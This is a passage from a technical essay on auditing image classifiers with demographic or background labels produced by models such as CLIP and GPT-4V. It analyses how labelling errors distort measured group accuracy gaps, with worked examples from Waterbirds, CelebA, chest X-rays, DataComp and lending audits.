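| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.0% | 60.0% | 40.2% | 67 |
| Gemma 3n | 74.2% | 38.3% | 31.7% | 65 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 57.5% | 21.7% | 12.5% | 60 |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni | 60.8% | 42.5% | 8.3% | 60 |

The models usually underestimated age. People over 70 made up a sixth of the sample, but only 4.3% of Gemini's answers and 2.1% of Qwen's were 70 or more. Even if all those answers were right, an "over 70" group based on Gemini's answers would include only about a quarter of the people who belong in it, and one based on Qwen's only about an eighth. Both groups would also tend to include the people who look oldest. All four models are small or fast, and larger ones may do better.

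Gender was much easier to label. On version 1, all four models correctly labelled at least 93% of women and 97% of men. Gemini mislabelled seven women and one man out of 120 each on version 1, but two women and four men on version 2. With so few errors, samples of this size can't establish which gender a model mislabels more often.

The exception was Phi-4, which fell from 95.4% on version 1 to 48.8% on version 2, slightly worse than guessing. It also chose the right country out of six for only 17.5% of people, when guessing would give 16.7%. The model may not have used these images at all. An auditor who relied on its earlier 95% would have produced nearly random groups from a new collection of similar pictures.

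Elobaid tested skin tone rather than race, using the six-type Fitzpatrick scale. Even trained dermatologists agree only moderately on these types, so an answer one type away from the reference label counted as correct. Qwen answered "type 3" for 99.8% of the version 2 images, which made it right about nearly everyone with types 2, 3 and 4 and wrong about everyone else. Without the breakdown by skin type, its overall accuracy of 50.0% could be mistaken for a modest ability to recognise skin tone. Gemini reached 87.8% overall and 93.3% for the darkest type.

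### Should a model assign these labels at all?

Some people object to inferring gender or race from a picture, however accurate the labels are. Labels based on appearance can misgender people, two gender categories leave some people out, and nobody asked the people in the pictures. Radford and colleagues add that FairFace's race categories omit large demographic groups. They also warn that a company could cite good results for underrepresented groups to justify using facial recognition, even though the technology could still harm those groups.

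The same labels also have uses outside auditing. *Scaling laws in zero-shot gender classification using CLIP* lists surveillance and targeted advertising among the applications of gender classification, and notes that CLIP could make it available to small projects with little expertise. Companies sometimes restrict such uses themselves. According to the 2024 study of facial impressions, OpenAI temporarily discontinued a GPT-4 feature partly because the model might comment on the gender or emotional state of people in pictures.

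The argument for labelling people is that nobody can measure a disparity between groups without knowing who belongs to them. IBM's classifier had 99% accuracy on several standard tests. Researchers found that it was much less accurate for dark-skinned women only when they sorted portraits by gender and skin type. Refusing to label anyone would have left these failures in place and made them harder to prove.

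This is a good argument for having group labels, but it doesn't show that a model should supply them. Muthukumar and colleagues sorted their portraits by skin type themselves, and Wolfe and colleagues used the volunteers' self-reported race. A model becomes attractive when there are too many pictures to label by hand or no way to ask the people in them. The argument also fails for people whom the categories leave out. Labelling everyone "male" or "female" can't show that a classifier fails non-binary people, so they risk being misgendered without the benefit of being counted.

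The objection has less force when an audit needs perceived gender. A classifier that responds to signs of gender will do so even if nobody records them, and an auditor who calls the label "perceived gender" makes no claim about anyone's identity. The auditor could also report only group accuracies and delete the individual labels so that others can't reuse them. When an audit needs self-described gender or race, the only reliable source is the people themselves, and deleting a model's labels afterwards doesn't make them more accurate.

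## How labelling errors change measured group accuracy

When an annotator model puts an image in the wrong group, the audited model's result on that image counts towards the wrong group's accuracy. Because the class is known, an image can only be misplaced between the two groups of its own class, so the effect can be worked out one class at a time. These errors don't change the accuracy on the class as a whole, so the auditor can't detect them from class accuracy.

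### Mixing two groups

For the waterbirds, let $A$ be the audited model's true accuracy on land backgrounds and $B$ that on water backgrounds, where "true" means according to the reference labels. The *precision* of a group is the share of the images placed in it that belong there. Let $q_1$ be the precision of "waterbirds on land" and $q_2$ that of "waterbirds on water".

Suppose first that labelling errors are *independent* of the audited model's mistakes within each true group. In other words, among waterbirds that really are on land, the audited model does equally well on those the annotator model labels correctly and those it mislabels, and likewise for water. Each measured accuracy is then a weighted average of the two true ones:

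$$\hat A=q_1A+(1-q_1)B,\qquad \hat B=q_2B+(1-q_2)A$$

Subtracting one from the other gives the measured gap:

$$\hat B-\hat A=(q_1+q_2-1)(B-A)$$

The factor $q_1+q_2-1$ is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for labels unrelated to the background. Under independence, labelling errors can't create a gap where none exists, but they shrink a real gap as long as the labels are better than random.

Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*, derive the same result for the gap in accuracy between two groups within one class. Their factor looks more complicated because they write it in terms of error rates and group sizes. If $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the true group sizes and $e_1$ and $e_2$ the shares of each group that the annotator model mislabels, then

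$$q_1=\frac{n_1(1-e_1)}{n_1(1-e_1)+n_2e_2}$$

and similarly for $q_2$. Substituting these into $q_1+q_2-1$ gives their expression.

Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, derive the same factor differently, by assuming that each observed group is a mixture of the two true groups. They use it to adjust the tolerance for gaps between groups. With a factor of 0.71, an audit that accepts measured gaps of up to 5 points would accept true gaps of up to 7.

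Labelling errors shrink the measured gap by $(2-q_1-q_2)$ times the true gap, so the largest gaps lose the most points. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) attributes a similar result to Zhu and colleagues (2023), who found that the error in a measured disparity is proportional to both the labelling error and the true disparity.

Awasthi and colleagues also tested a case in which independence approximately held. One network predicted from a footballer's age and overall rating whether he earned more than the median wage, and another guessed from his name whether he was English or German. The second network was wrong about a quarter of the time. On average, the true gap between the nationalities was 14 points, and the estimate based on guessed nationalities was off by 8.3 points. With equal group sizes and error rates, the theory predicts that the measured gap would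 shrink by half, or 7 points, which roughly matches the result.

### The Waterbirds training set

Ghosal and Li published CLIP's agreement rates for the four Waterbirds groups, from which the precision of each group can be calculated. This calculation assumes that they measured the rates on the training set, which has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. An audit set with the same imbalance would give the same precision for each group.

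| Group according to CLIP | Images placed there | Images that belong there | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 65 | 47 | 72.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,048 | 1,039 | 99.1% |
| Landbirds on water | 257 | 163 | 63.4% |
| Landbirds on land | 3,425 | 3,404 | 99.4% |

CLIP mislabels only 1.7% of the waterbirds on water, but those 18 images end up in a group with 47 correctly labelled ones.

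Suppose the audited model's true accuracy is 60% for waterbirds on land and 95% for waterbirds on water. Under independence, the auditor measures $0.723\times60\%+0.277\times95\%$, or about 70%, for the first group. The second group's measured accuracy remains about 95%, because nine extra images among 1,048 barely change the average. The measured gap is therefore about 25 points instead of the true 35.

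The factor for landbirds is worse, at 0.63, so a 35-point gap would shrink to 22 points. The accuracy measured for a group depends on the group's precision, which is lowest for landbirds on water. This is easy to miss because the published agreement figures are recalls, the shares of each true group that CLIP finds. Recall is lowest for waterbirds on land (83.9%) and higher for landbirds on water (88.6%).

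Labelling errors change each group's measured accuracy by a different amount, so an auditor can misidentify the worst group. Suppose the true accuracies are 60% for landbirds on water, 65% for waterbirds on land, 99% for landbirds on land and 95% for waterbirds on water. The measured accuracy is about 74% for landbirds on water and 73% for waterbirds on land, so the order of the two weakest groups reverses.

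High agreement doesn't rule out the same problem on CelebA. Even the best published worst-group agreement, 97.1%, is consistent with CLIP labelling up to 2.9% of the blond women "male". At that rate, about 600 women in the training set would be added to the 1,387 blond men, and the group's precision would be roughly 70%. The actual precision may be much higher, but it can't be calculated from the worst-group agreement alone.

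### Rare groups and the direction of the errors

The same labelling error rates distort a minority group's measured accuracy much less when the groups are made equal in size. In the table, CLIP's two error rates for waterbirds and the true accuracies of 60% and 95% are fixed, and only the share of waterbirds on land varies.

| Share of waterbirds on land | Precision of "waterbirds on land" | Measured accuracy on land | Measured accuracy on water | Measured gap |
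|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 61% | 90% | 29 points |
| 20% | 93% | 63% | 94% | 31 points |
| 5% | 72% | 70% | 95% | 25 points |
| 1% | 33% | 83% | 95% | 12 points |

When the groups are equal in size, the auditor measures the worst group's accuracy almost exactly. The remaining error is now in the measured accuracy for waterbirds on water, which drops from 95% to 90% because images that CLIP wrongly labels "water" now make up 14% of that group. When only 1% of waterbirds are on land, two-thirds of the images that CLIP's labels place in that minority group don't belong there.

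An annotator model's precision depends on the group proportions in the data, so a model that looks suitable on the evenly split Waterbirds test set can be much less suitable for an ordinary collection of photographs. The auditor needs the precision at the proportions of the collection being audited.

Wrongly including an image in a rare group also does more harm than missing one. CLIP mislabels 27 waterbird images. If all 27 were waterbirds on land labelled "water", the smaller group would keep only 29 images, but all of them would belong there, and the factor would be 0.98. If they were instead all waterbirds on water labelled "land", the factor would be 0.67.

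Awasthi and colleagues prove a related result for equally large groups. If the total number of errors is fixed and the labels are better than random, the measured gap is closest to the true one when all the errors fall on one group. The advantage is small, since the measured gap is 0.80 times the true gap with 10% errors in each group and 0.83 times with 20% in one group and none in the other. When one group is rare, as with the 27 errors, the measured gap also depends heavily on which group the errors fall on. Even if the 29 remaining images are all labelled correctly, they give a noisy estimate and may not resemble the 27 that are missing.

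### Why the share of each background looks right

More than a quarter of the training-set waterbirds that CLIP labels as on land are actually on water. Comparing overall shares would probably not reveal these errors, because CLIP labels 94.2% of the waterbirds as on water, close to the 95.0% in the reference labels.

Labelling errors in opposite directions partly offset each other in a group's size. Errors move nine waterbirds out of the land group and 18 into it, so the group grows by only nine, less than 1% of all waterbirds. Its membership changes more than its size does, because the 18 images added are different from the nine removed.

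Some audits only need to estimate each group's share of a dataset. *Fairness is in the details* (Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes, 2025) audits face datasets for under-represented groups, using statistical tests that account for the annotator model's imprecision. A dataset that passes such a test may still have too many labelling errors to measure a classifier's accuracy on each group.

Group shares can also be badly wrong when most errors run in one direction. Kurbucz (2026), in *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities*, cites a study of North Carolina voter records in which a commercial file undercounted African-American voters by 28.2 points. According to the study, 11.9 of those points came from assigning each voter the single most probable race.

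### More images don't help

A larger audit set reduces the noise in measured accuracy but leaves the contamination as it is. With 65 images and a measured accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 5.7 points. The contamination adds 9.7 points to the true 60%. Kurbucz gives a formula for how often a confidence interval around a biased estimate contains the true value. For a 95% interval it is

$$\Phi(1.96-\nu)-\Phi(-1.96-\nu)$$

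where $\nu$ is the bias divided by the standard error and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Kurbucz derives it for regression coefficients, but it works for any estimate with roughly normal errors. Here $\nu$ is 1.7, so the "95%" interval contains the true accuracy about 60% of the time. With ten times as many images it would almost never do so, because the interval would be narrow and centred on the wrong value.

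### When both models err on the same images

Everything so far except the precisions and shares depends on independence. Without it, the same numbers of labelling errors can produce very different results.

Suppose the audited model correctly classifies 34 of the 56 waterbirds on land (61%) and 17 of the 18 images that CLIP wrongly adds to the group. The measured accuracy then depends on which nine waterbirds CLIP leaves out.

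- If the audited model gets all nine right, the group keeps 25 of its 34 successes. Together with the 17 from outside, that makes 42 correct out of 65, or 65%.
- If it gets all nine wrong, the group keeps all 34, which makes 51 out of 65, or 78%.

If CLIP's labelling errors were independent of the audited model's errors, the measured accuracy would be 70%. But the 18 added images may not be typical of waterbirds on water. Suppose the model classifies 1,004 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water correctly. The 18 could all be among the 53 it gets wrong, or all among those it gets right. Across the extreme cases, the measured gap can be anywhere from 14 to 58 points when the true gap is 34. CLIP's agreement rates are the same in every case, so the auditor can't use them to determine whether the measured gap is too small or too large.

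Enough labelling errors of the right kind can make a measured accuracy gap vanish. For example, if a model correctly classifies five of ten waterbirds on land backgrounds and nine of ten on water backgrounds, the true gap is 40 points. If the annotator model mislabels the backgrounds of two failures on land and two successes on water, each measured group has seven successes out of ten. The measured gap is then zero, even though 80% of the labels are correct. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) uses counterexamples to prove the general result, which it calls folklore, that a model whose outputs are unrelated to the inferred groups can still treat the true groups differently.

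### Why CLIP's errors are unlikely to be independent

Awasthi and colleagues expect independence to hold when the two models use unrelated features, like the footballers' names and ages, or when the labelling errors are random, as they might be with crowd workers. An image audit with CLIP fits neither case well, since the annotator model and the audited model take the same image as input.

The connection is closest when the audited model is CLIP itself or a classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors. Let $h$ be an image's vector, $u$ the text vector for the water prompt minus the one for the forest prompt, and $w$ the weights of a classifier that separates waterbirds from landbirds. Ignoring any constant term in the classifier, the background label depends on the sign of $h\cdot u$ and the class prediction on the sign of $h\cdot w$. If $u$ and $w$ point partly in the same direction, whatever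 makes CLIP mislabel a forest as water also pushes the classifier towards "waterbird". The two directions overlap when the classifier relies on the background, so independence between labelling errors and classification errors is least plausible when the classifier has the fault the audit is meant to detect.

A classifier with its own image network could show the same pattern. For example, both models may treat a forest with a pond as water. If the bird itself affects CLIP's background label, the effect would be in the same direction. CLIP would be more likely to label the background "water" for a gull that looks especially like a waterbird, and the classifier would be more likely to identify that gull correctly.

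In all these cases, the classifier correctly classifies most of the waterbirds that CLIP drops from the land group and is more likely to misclassify the ones CLIP adds, such as a gull on a wide beach. Both changes lower the measured accuracy of the minority group and so counteract the shrinkage.

A simple model gives a rough estimate of the size of this effect. Within each true group, CLIP's score for water and the classifier's score for "waterbird" are both normally distributed across images, with some correlation between them. The table uses CLIP's error rates on the training set and true accuracies of 60% and 95%, a gap of 35 points.

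| Correlation between the scores | Measured accuracy, waterbirds on land | Measured accuracy, waterbirds on water | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 95% | 25 points |
| 0.25 | 65% | 95% | 30 points |
| 0.5 | 58% | 95% | 37 points |
| 0.75 | 49% | 96% | 47 points |

At a correlation between 0.4 and 0.5, the two effects cancel and the audit happens to be right. At higher correlations, the audit overstates the gap. In the extreme case, a classifier that follows CLIP's background label would have a true accuracy of 16% on land and 98% on water, but the audit would report 0% and 100%.

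Some images could have the opposite effect. If a picture is blurred or the bird covers most of it, CLIP may mislabel the background and the classifier may also misclassify the bird. Losing such images from the land group through mislabelling would raise its measured accuracy. I expect the shared reliance on the background to matter more, but this is an inference from how the models work, and the correlations in the table are assumptions.

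### Conditions for overstating or understating a gap

The most developed theory of this problem comes from lending. Except for mortgages, US law generally bars lenders from asking for an applicant's race, so regulators have inferred it from surnames and addresses. They used this method in a case that led to a $98 million fine against a car-loan company. Critics objected that the method appeared to exaggerate disparities, and in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) set out to explain why.

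Their first example has two neighbourhoods with 100 people each. In the rich one, 70 people belong to group $a$ and 30 to group $b$. In the poor one, the numbers are reversed. A bank approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and no one in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% for group $a$ and 30% for group $b$. An auditor who assigns everyone to the majority group of their neighbourhood measures 100% and 0%. The measured gap is 100 points instead of 40 because the neighbourhood determines both the inferred group and the decision. The gap in a classifier's accuracy between groups can be overstated in the same way when its predictions follow CLIP's background label.

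Chen and colleagues then derive general conditions from four comparisons. They state these conditions for average outcomes such as loan approvals, but they also apply to an accuracy audit if the outcome is a correct classification and the audit covers one class at a time. The comparisons below are for waterbirds and assume that accuracy is truly higher on water.

| First set of images | Second set of images | First set's accuracy under independence |
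|---|---|---|
| On land, labelled "water" | On water, labelled "water" | lower |
| On land, labelled "land" | On water, labelled "land" | lower |
| On water, labelled "water" | On water, labelled "land" | equal |
| On land, labelled "water" | On land, labelled "land" | equal |

If accuracy on the first set is at least as high as on the second in every row, and higher in at least one, the audit overstates the gap. If it is no higher in any row, and lower in at least one, the audit understates the gap. Independence meets the second condition, consistent with the shrinkage formula. If accuracy on the first set is higher in some rows and lower in others, the result depends on the sizes of the differences and on how many images each kind of error affects.

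For a classifier that relies on the background, the top two rows and the bottom two probably show opposite effects. The actual background still affects the classifier's accuracy, so accuracy on the first set tends to be lower in the top two rows. But the classifier is more accurate on waterbirds whose background looks like water, whatever the reference label, so accuracy on the first set is higher in the bottom two.

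Chen and colleagues found a conflict of this kind in about 17 million US mortgage applications with self-reported race. They inferred each applicant's race from the composition of the neighbourhood alone. Three of the four comparisons would have led the audit to understate the gap in loan approval between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, but the fourth outweighed them, so the audit overstated the gap. The method failed to identify Black and Hispanic applicants who lived outside neighbourhoods dominated by their own group, and these applicants were more likely to get a loan than those who lived inside them.

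The overstatement grew when Chen and colleagues kept only the more confident labels. Raising the confidence threshold from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%. An auditor who discards CLIP's less confident labels could have the same problem, because the remaining images have the clearest backgrounds.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, review other lending studies that compared inferred race with a benchmark. Some found that inferred race exaggerated disparities, while others found that it reduced them. In their own data on car insurance in North Carolina, the errors in inferred race varied with the racial composition and wealth of the area and remained correlated with prices after statistical controls. The measured disparities could therefore be too small or too large.

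Awasthi and colleagues show that the accuracy of group labels may be a poor guide to the error in a measured gap. They trained a model to predict from census data whether a person had a high income. The share of high earners the model recognised differed by 11.5 percentage points between men and women. They then measured this gap using gender labels from seven classifiers, whose accuracy ranged only from 82.7% to 84.5%. The measured gaps ranged from 10.3 to 20.5 points, and six of the seven were too large. The least accurate gender classifier came closest to the true gap, with 12.0 points. In a separate test, the researchers found that independence clearly failed in these data.

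They also prove that even a gender classifier with the lowest achievable error rate can make a model with no gap appear to have one of 100 points.

### Soft labels

Counting each image partly towards both groups can avoid some of these errors. In the example with two neighbourhoods, each person in the rich one would count as 70% $a$ and 30% $b$. The weighted approval rates are then 70% and 30%, which match the true rates.

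Chen and colleagues show that this weighted average is correct in large samples if the probabilities are correct and the outcome is unrelated to the true group among cases with the same probability. In their example, everyone in a neighbourhood gets the same decision, so the second condition holds. It fails in the mortgage data, where White applicants were mostly more likely to get a loan than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. There, the weighted average understated the gap.

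The equivalent condition for Waterbirds is that, among waterbird images to which CLIP gives the same probability of "water", the classifier is equally accurate on land and water backgrounds. This is doubtful because the classifier sees the whole picture and may recognise the background better than CLIP does. If it does worse on the images that really show land, even at the same CLIP probability, the weighted average will understate the accuracy gap.

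Kurbucz uses soft labels differently, fitting a line that relates the outcome to the probability. If waterbirds given an 88% probability of land are on land 88% of the time, and accuracy depends only on the true background, their average accuracy should be $0.88A+0.12B$. Extending the line to probabilities of 100% and 0% gives $A$ and $B$. This works when the annotator model's score gives no further information about the outcome once the true group is known. The weighted average requires nearly the opposite, that the true group gives no further information once the score is known. Similar gaps from both methods would give an auditor some reassurance, but if the gaps differ, the auditor can't tell from the labels alone which to believe.

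Both methods need correct probabilities, and CLIP's probabilities depend on the temperature. If the probabilities are correct, turning them into hard labels discards useful information. In Kurbucz's main simulation, the confidence interval based on hard labels was 39% narrower than the correct one and contained the true value only 1% of the time.

### More than two groups

When the attribute has three or more values, as in an audit by race or age band, each group's measured accuracy is a mixture of all the groups' true accuracies. Xin and colleagues derive this for regressions that use inferred race. Under certain conditions, the measured groups differ less from one another overall than the true groups do.

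Even under independence, labelling errors can still widen the measured gap between two particular groups. Suppose a face classifier has true accuracies of 90%, 85% and 50% for three groups, and a fifth of the people the annotator model places in the second group actually belong to the third. The second group's measured accuracy is $0.8\times85\%+0.2\times50\%=78\%$. If the first group's labels are perfect, the measured gap between the first two groups is 12 points instead of 5. Kurbucz likewise finds that hard labels distort some comparisons between groups far more than others.

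A single correction factor for the whole audit therefore won't work with several groups. The auditor would need to know how often the annotator model confuses each pair of groups, separately for each class, and whether the audited model does unusually well or badly on the mislabelled images. Awasthi and colleagues prove that, even with two groups, no attribute classifier can guarantee a meaningful estimate of the gap without some examples for which both the class and the true attribute are known.

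## Audits and training runs that relied on model-made labels

Researchers have used model-made labels to audit medical classifiers, data filters and image search. They checked these labels only lightly or not at all, so the reliability of each result depends on how many wrong labels it would take to change the conclusion. Other experiments train classifiers on model-made labels and test them against reference labels. Training can succeed even with labels that would badly mislead an audit, so good test results don't show that the labels are accurate enough for auditing.

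### Chest drains in X-rays

Setlur and colleagues audited a standard classifier for pneumothorax after GPT-4V had labelled the chest drains in 2,400 X-rays from a public collection. The classifier used image vectors from MedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP. Its accuracy was 76.10% on average but 51.79% on its worst group. They present this gap as evidence that a model can expose a classifier's reliance on a spurious attribute when no drain labels are public. They report no comparison between GPT-4V's labels and a radiologist's. They also don't say which group was the worst, how many images it contained, or how accurate the classifier was on the other three groups.

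A classifier that ignored drains could produce the same gap. If it is weak on one class, its worst-group accuracy is low whichever attribute defines the groups. Suppose a third of the patients have a pneumothorax. With or without a drain present, the classifier recognises 52% of these cases and correctly clears 88% of the other patients. Its average accuracy is 76% and its worst-group accuracy is 52%, almost exactly the published figures. Assigning the drain labels at random would give about the same figures.

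The published figures can't show that the classifier relies on drains, because they don't allow a comparison of X-rays with and without a drain within the same class. Setlur and colleagues do mention that the worst group is not the smallest one. This could be because the classifier relies on drains and so does badly on untreated patients, who may well outnumber healthy people with a drain. But a classifier that is simply bad at recognising pneumothorax would also do badly on those patients.

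Even a gap within one class could have several causes. Doctors are more likely to drain a large pneumothorax than a small one, and a large one is easier to see. Patients without a drain could therefore be harder for any classifier to diagnose.

GPT-4V's errors could also depend on the disease. Its prompt explains which way the tube points in a pneumothorax, and a visible collapsed lung might make a "Yes" answer more likely. In a hypothetical set of 400 patients with a pneumothorax, 200 have a large one and 200 a small one, and half of each group have a drain. The classifier recognises 80% of the large cases and 40% of the small ones, so its accuracy is 60% with or without a drain. If GPT-4V reports a drain in 30 of the 100 large cases that have none, and misses it in 30 of the 100 small cases that have one, its labels are 85% correct. But the classifier's measured accuracy is then 66% for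 patients labelled as having a drain and 54% for those labelled as having none.

Chance is less likely to explain the full 24 points. If the 51.79% accuracy comes from a single run, the group must contain at least 56 images, because no smaller group can have an accuracy that rounds to that figure. The standard error of the accuracy is therefore at most about 7 points.

Setlur and colleagues also used the drain labels for training. Their method, *Prompting for Robustness*, gets attribute labels from a model and trains a classifier with group DRO on the resulting groups. It raised worst-group accuracy on the X-rays to 68.55%, while the best of six other methods reached 60.15%. But GPT-4V's labels also defined the test groups, which favours the only method trained on them. Even random drain labels might have produced some of the improvement, because group DRO would still have put more weight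 on the class with the higher loss.

The audit shows that the classifier often fails on one combination of disease and GPT-4V answer. Earlier research that Setlur and colleagues cite makes it plausible that the classifier relies on drains, but their own figures add little support for this. They have released the labelled X-rays as a benchmark, so later papers may treat GPT-4V's answers as reference labels.

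### Men and women in web images

In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) audited the standard filter of DataComp, a project for building image-text datasets from pairs collected on the web. The filter uses CLIP to score how well each image matches its text, and keeps the top-scoring 30% of pairs. To find out whether it discards pictures of some groups of people more often than others, they measured each group's *pass rate*, the share of its images that the filter keeps.

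The web images have no gender or race labels. From a sample of 100,000, the researchers kept the roughly 11,000 images in which Amazon's face-analysis service, Rekognition, found exactly one face. Rekognition also labelled gender and age. The researchers made a second set of labels by comparing each face's CLIP vector with those of the studio portraits in the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects stated their own gender and race. Each face received the most common gender among its seven nearest portraits and the most common race among its five nearest.

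This method labelled gender correctly for all 160 held-out portraits, so its error rate on similar portraits is probably below about 2%. But faces on the web may be small, blurred, turned away or very young, and the portraits include no such cases. The researchers also chose the number of neighbours that gave the highest accuracy on held-out portraits. If these were the same 160, the result is slightly too favourable.

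On the web images, the CLIP-based method and Rekognition gave the same gender for 95.4% of 5,514 faces. The comparison covered only faces whose seven nearest portraits all had the same gender, about half of the total and probably the easier half. On the 254 faces where the methods disagreed, the CLIP-based label matched human judgement more often. The researchers report no such check of the faces where the methods agreed, although both could be wrong there.

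On these 5,514 faces, the filter kept 608 of the 2,444 labelled female (24.9%) and 847 of the 3,070 labelled male (27.6%). Even if the filter kept men and women at the same rate, 74 wrong labels (1.3% of the total) could produce this 2.7-point gap. This would happen if 37 women in images that passed were labelled male and 37 men in images that failed were labelled female.

Errors are unlikely to match the filter's decisions so closely, and errors unrelated to those decisions would shrink a real gap. Rekognition's labels also gave a larger gap, 3.8 points, across all 11,000 images. Since Rekognition is a separate system, a quirk of CLIP's vectors probably didn't create the difference. The evidence for this argument is the agreement between the two annotators, and the 100% on portraits adds almost nothing to it.

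By Rekognition's labels, the filter kept more images of women than of men among people under 20, and more images of men among people over 20. These results by age are less certain, because gender labels are least reliable for children and the researchers report no check of Rekognition's age labels.

Even on the 160 portraits, the race labels were right for 90.6% of faces overall but only 65.0% of Latino women. If the held-out set contained 20 Latino women, 13 were labelled correctly, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. On the web, about two-thirds of the faces were labelled White. A small percentage of White faces mislabelled as Latino could therefore make up much of the Latino group, so the published difference in pass rate between these two groups needs to be checked with better labels.

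Hong and colleagues call the groups "imputed" and treat the CLIP-based labels as a description of how CLIP groups faces. The filter keeps fewer of the faces that CLIP places near portraits of women, no matter how many of the labels are wrong, but the labels would have to be right to show that it discards more pictures of women. Several of the audit's other findings don't rely on face labels. The filter kept 48% of the pairs with English text, a higher share than for any other language, and it discarded texts containing words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" more often than texts that mention other identities.

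### Captions from one model, an audit of another

*SPELUNKA*, by Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), audits models that rank images by how well they match a query such as "person", and looks for associations that nobody has named in advance. A captioning model first describes every image, and a language model extracts the objects and descriptions from each caption as labels, so an image is labeled "smiling" if its caption mentions smiling. The auditor then compares how common each label is among the audited model's top-ranked images with how common it is in the whole collection.

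One of the audited models, AIMV2, ranked faces from FairFace for the query "person". Captions mentioned an "Asian woman" 18.7 percentage points more often among its top-ranked images than in the whole set. For "smiling", the difference was 12.3 points.

Wrong captions shrink these differences in a predictable way under certain conditions. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a caption mentions something that is in the image, and $\beta$ the probability that it mentions something that isn't. The expected difference is then

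$$\Delta_{\text{measured}}=(\alpha-\beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}$$

If $\alpha$ is 60% and $\beta$ is 5%, a true difference of 20 points appears as 11. Parent and colleagues conclude that a biased captioning model doesn't change the direction of a result, as long as it detects each element better than chance.

This requires $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to be the same among the top-ranked images as in the whole collection. The derivation lets them vary by attribute, such as smiles or neckties, but not by image clarity. Suppose 40% of all the people are smiling, but only 35% of those in the top-ranked images. If the top-ranked images show faces more clearly, captions might mention 70% of the smiles there and only 50% overall. Captions would then mention smiling for 24.5% of the top-ranked images and 20% of the whole collection, so the audit would report that the model favours smiling people when it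 does the opposite.

Small samples limit the guarantee further. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the measured difference lies within

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac12\left(\frac1k+\frac1n\right)\ln\frac4\delta}$$

of its expected value, where $k$ is the number of top-ranked images and $n$ the size of the collection. Parent and colleagues used at most 2,000 images per concept. If they counted the top 5%, as they do in another of their tests, $k$ is 100 and $\varepsilon$ is 15 points at 95% confidence. They report differences from 5 points upwards, based on a resampling method that gives narrower margins. Resampling shows how much the result varies with the choice of images, but it can't detect errors in the captions.

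The most convincing of several checks used an attribute that the researchers had added themselves. They turned half of a set of television pictures grey and had CLIP rank them all for the query "expensive". None of the top 20 was grey, which would happen about one time in a million if colour made no difference, and the captions identified the pattern. But black-and-white pictures are easy to recognise, so this is weak evidence that the method works for attributes that are harder to recognise.

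The other checks are weaker. On a set of jewellery photographs, the captions gave proportions of rings, necklaces and other types that closely matched the dataset's labels, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out in such totals. On Waterbirds, the captions often mentioned water, ocean, trees and forest, which shows that they describe the backgrounds. However, the test didn't compare the backgrounds with the types of bird, so it doesn't show that the method detects the correlation between them.

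Parent and colleagues also repeated the "person" query on a second set of faces, where 14 of 15 associations from FairFace had the same direction. They take this as evidence that the associations come from the audited models, but the captioning model could make the same errors on both sets. Changing the captioning model is a better test, and three captioning models gave broadly similar labels on the jewellery photographs and on pictures of happy people. For the result about Asian faces, FairFace's own race and gender labels could replace the captions, but Parent and colleagues don't report that comparison.

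The large differences the method finds are useful leads for an auditor to check. An element's absence from the list means much less, because captions often leave out what their writers take for granted. If captions rarely call anyone White, $\alpha$ is close to zero for "White man", and even a model that strongly favoured White men would stay below the 5-point threshold.

### Do robust classifiers prove that the labels are good?

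Comparing training results seems to avoid these problems. If a classifier trained with CLIP's group labels does nearly as well as one trained with reference labels, one could argue that CLIP's labels must be nearly as good. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test sets, where the reference labels define the groups.

| Source | Training method | Group labels for training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
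|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosal and Li | Ordinary | none | 63.2% | 47.2% |
| Ghosal and Li | Group DRO | reference labels | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Ghosal and Li | Group DRO | CLIP, hard labels | 87.6% | 87.8% |
| Ghosal and Li | Group DRO adapted to soft labels | CLIP, soft labels | 89.4% | 88.8% |
| Setlur and colleagues | Ordinary | none | 70.71% | 54.84% |
| Setlur and colleagues | Group DRO | reference labels | 93.23% | 90.79% |
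| Setlur and colleagues | Group DRO | CLIP, hard labels | 91.05% | 88.05% |

CLIP's labels produce at least about 90% of the improvement that reference labels do, which is an excellent result for someone who only wants a more robust classifier.

The accuracy of a model trained on CLIP's labels is a poor measure of the quality of those labels. Setlur and colleagues lost more accuracy by using CLIP's labels on CelebA (2.7 points) than on Waterbirds (2.2), although CLIP labels gender in CelebA far better than backgrounds in Waterbirds. On CelebA, Ghosal and Li got a slightly higher score with CLIP's soft labels than with the reference labels, but the 0.1-point difference is much smaller than the variation between their training runs, and the two scores come from different training methods. With hard labels and the same method, using CLIP's labels lowered the score by 3.1 points on Waterbirds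 and 0.9 on CelebA.

Some methods make a classifier robust without attribute labels for the training images. *Just Train Twice* trains one classifier, then trains a second, giving more weight to the images the first got wrong. In tests by Setlur and colleagues, it reached 85.86% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group. In a comparison by Jiang and colleagues, however, a classifier's errors were very poor background labels. Stopping the first classifier's training early would probably find more of the minority images, but its errors would still be unsuitable as background labels.

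The clearest evidence comes from the background classifiers that Ghosal and Li trained on all or 5% of the validation set. The share of correct images in each group follows from their agreement figures, again assuming that those figures describe the training set. The table compares how the same labels would affect an audit and training. The audit column reuses the earlier example, with true accuracies of 60% on land and 95% on water, and independent errors.

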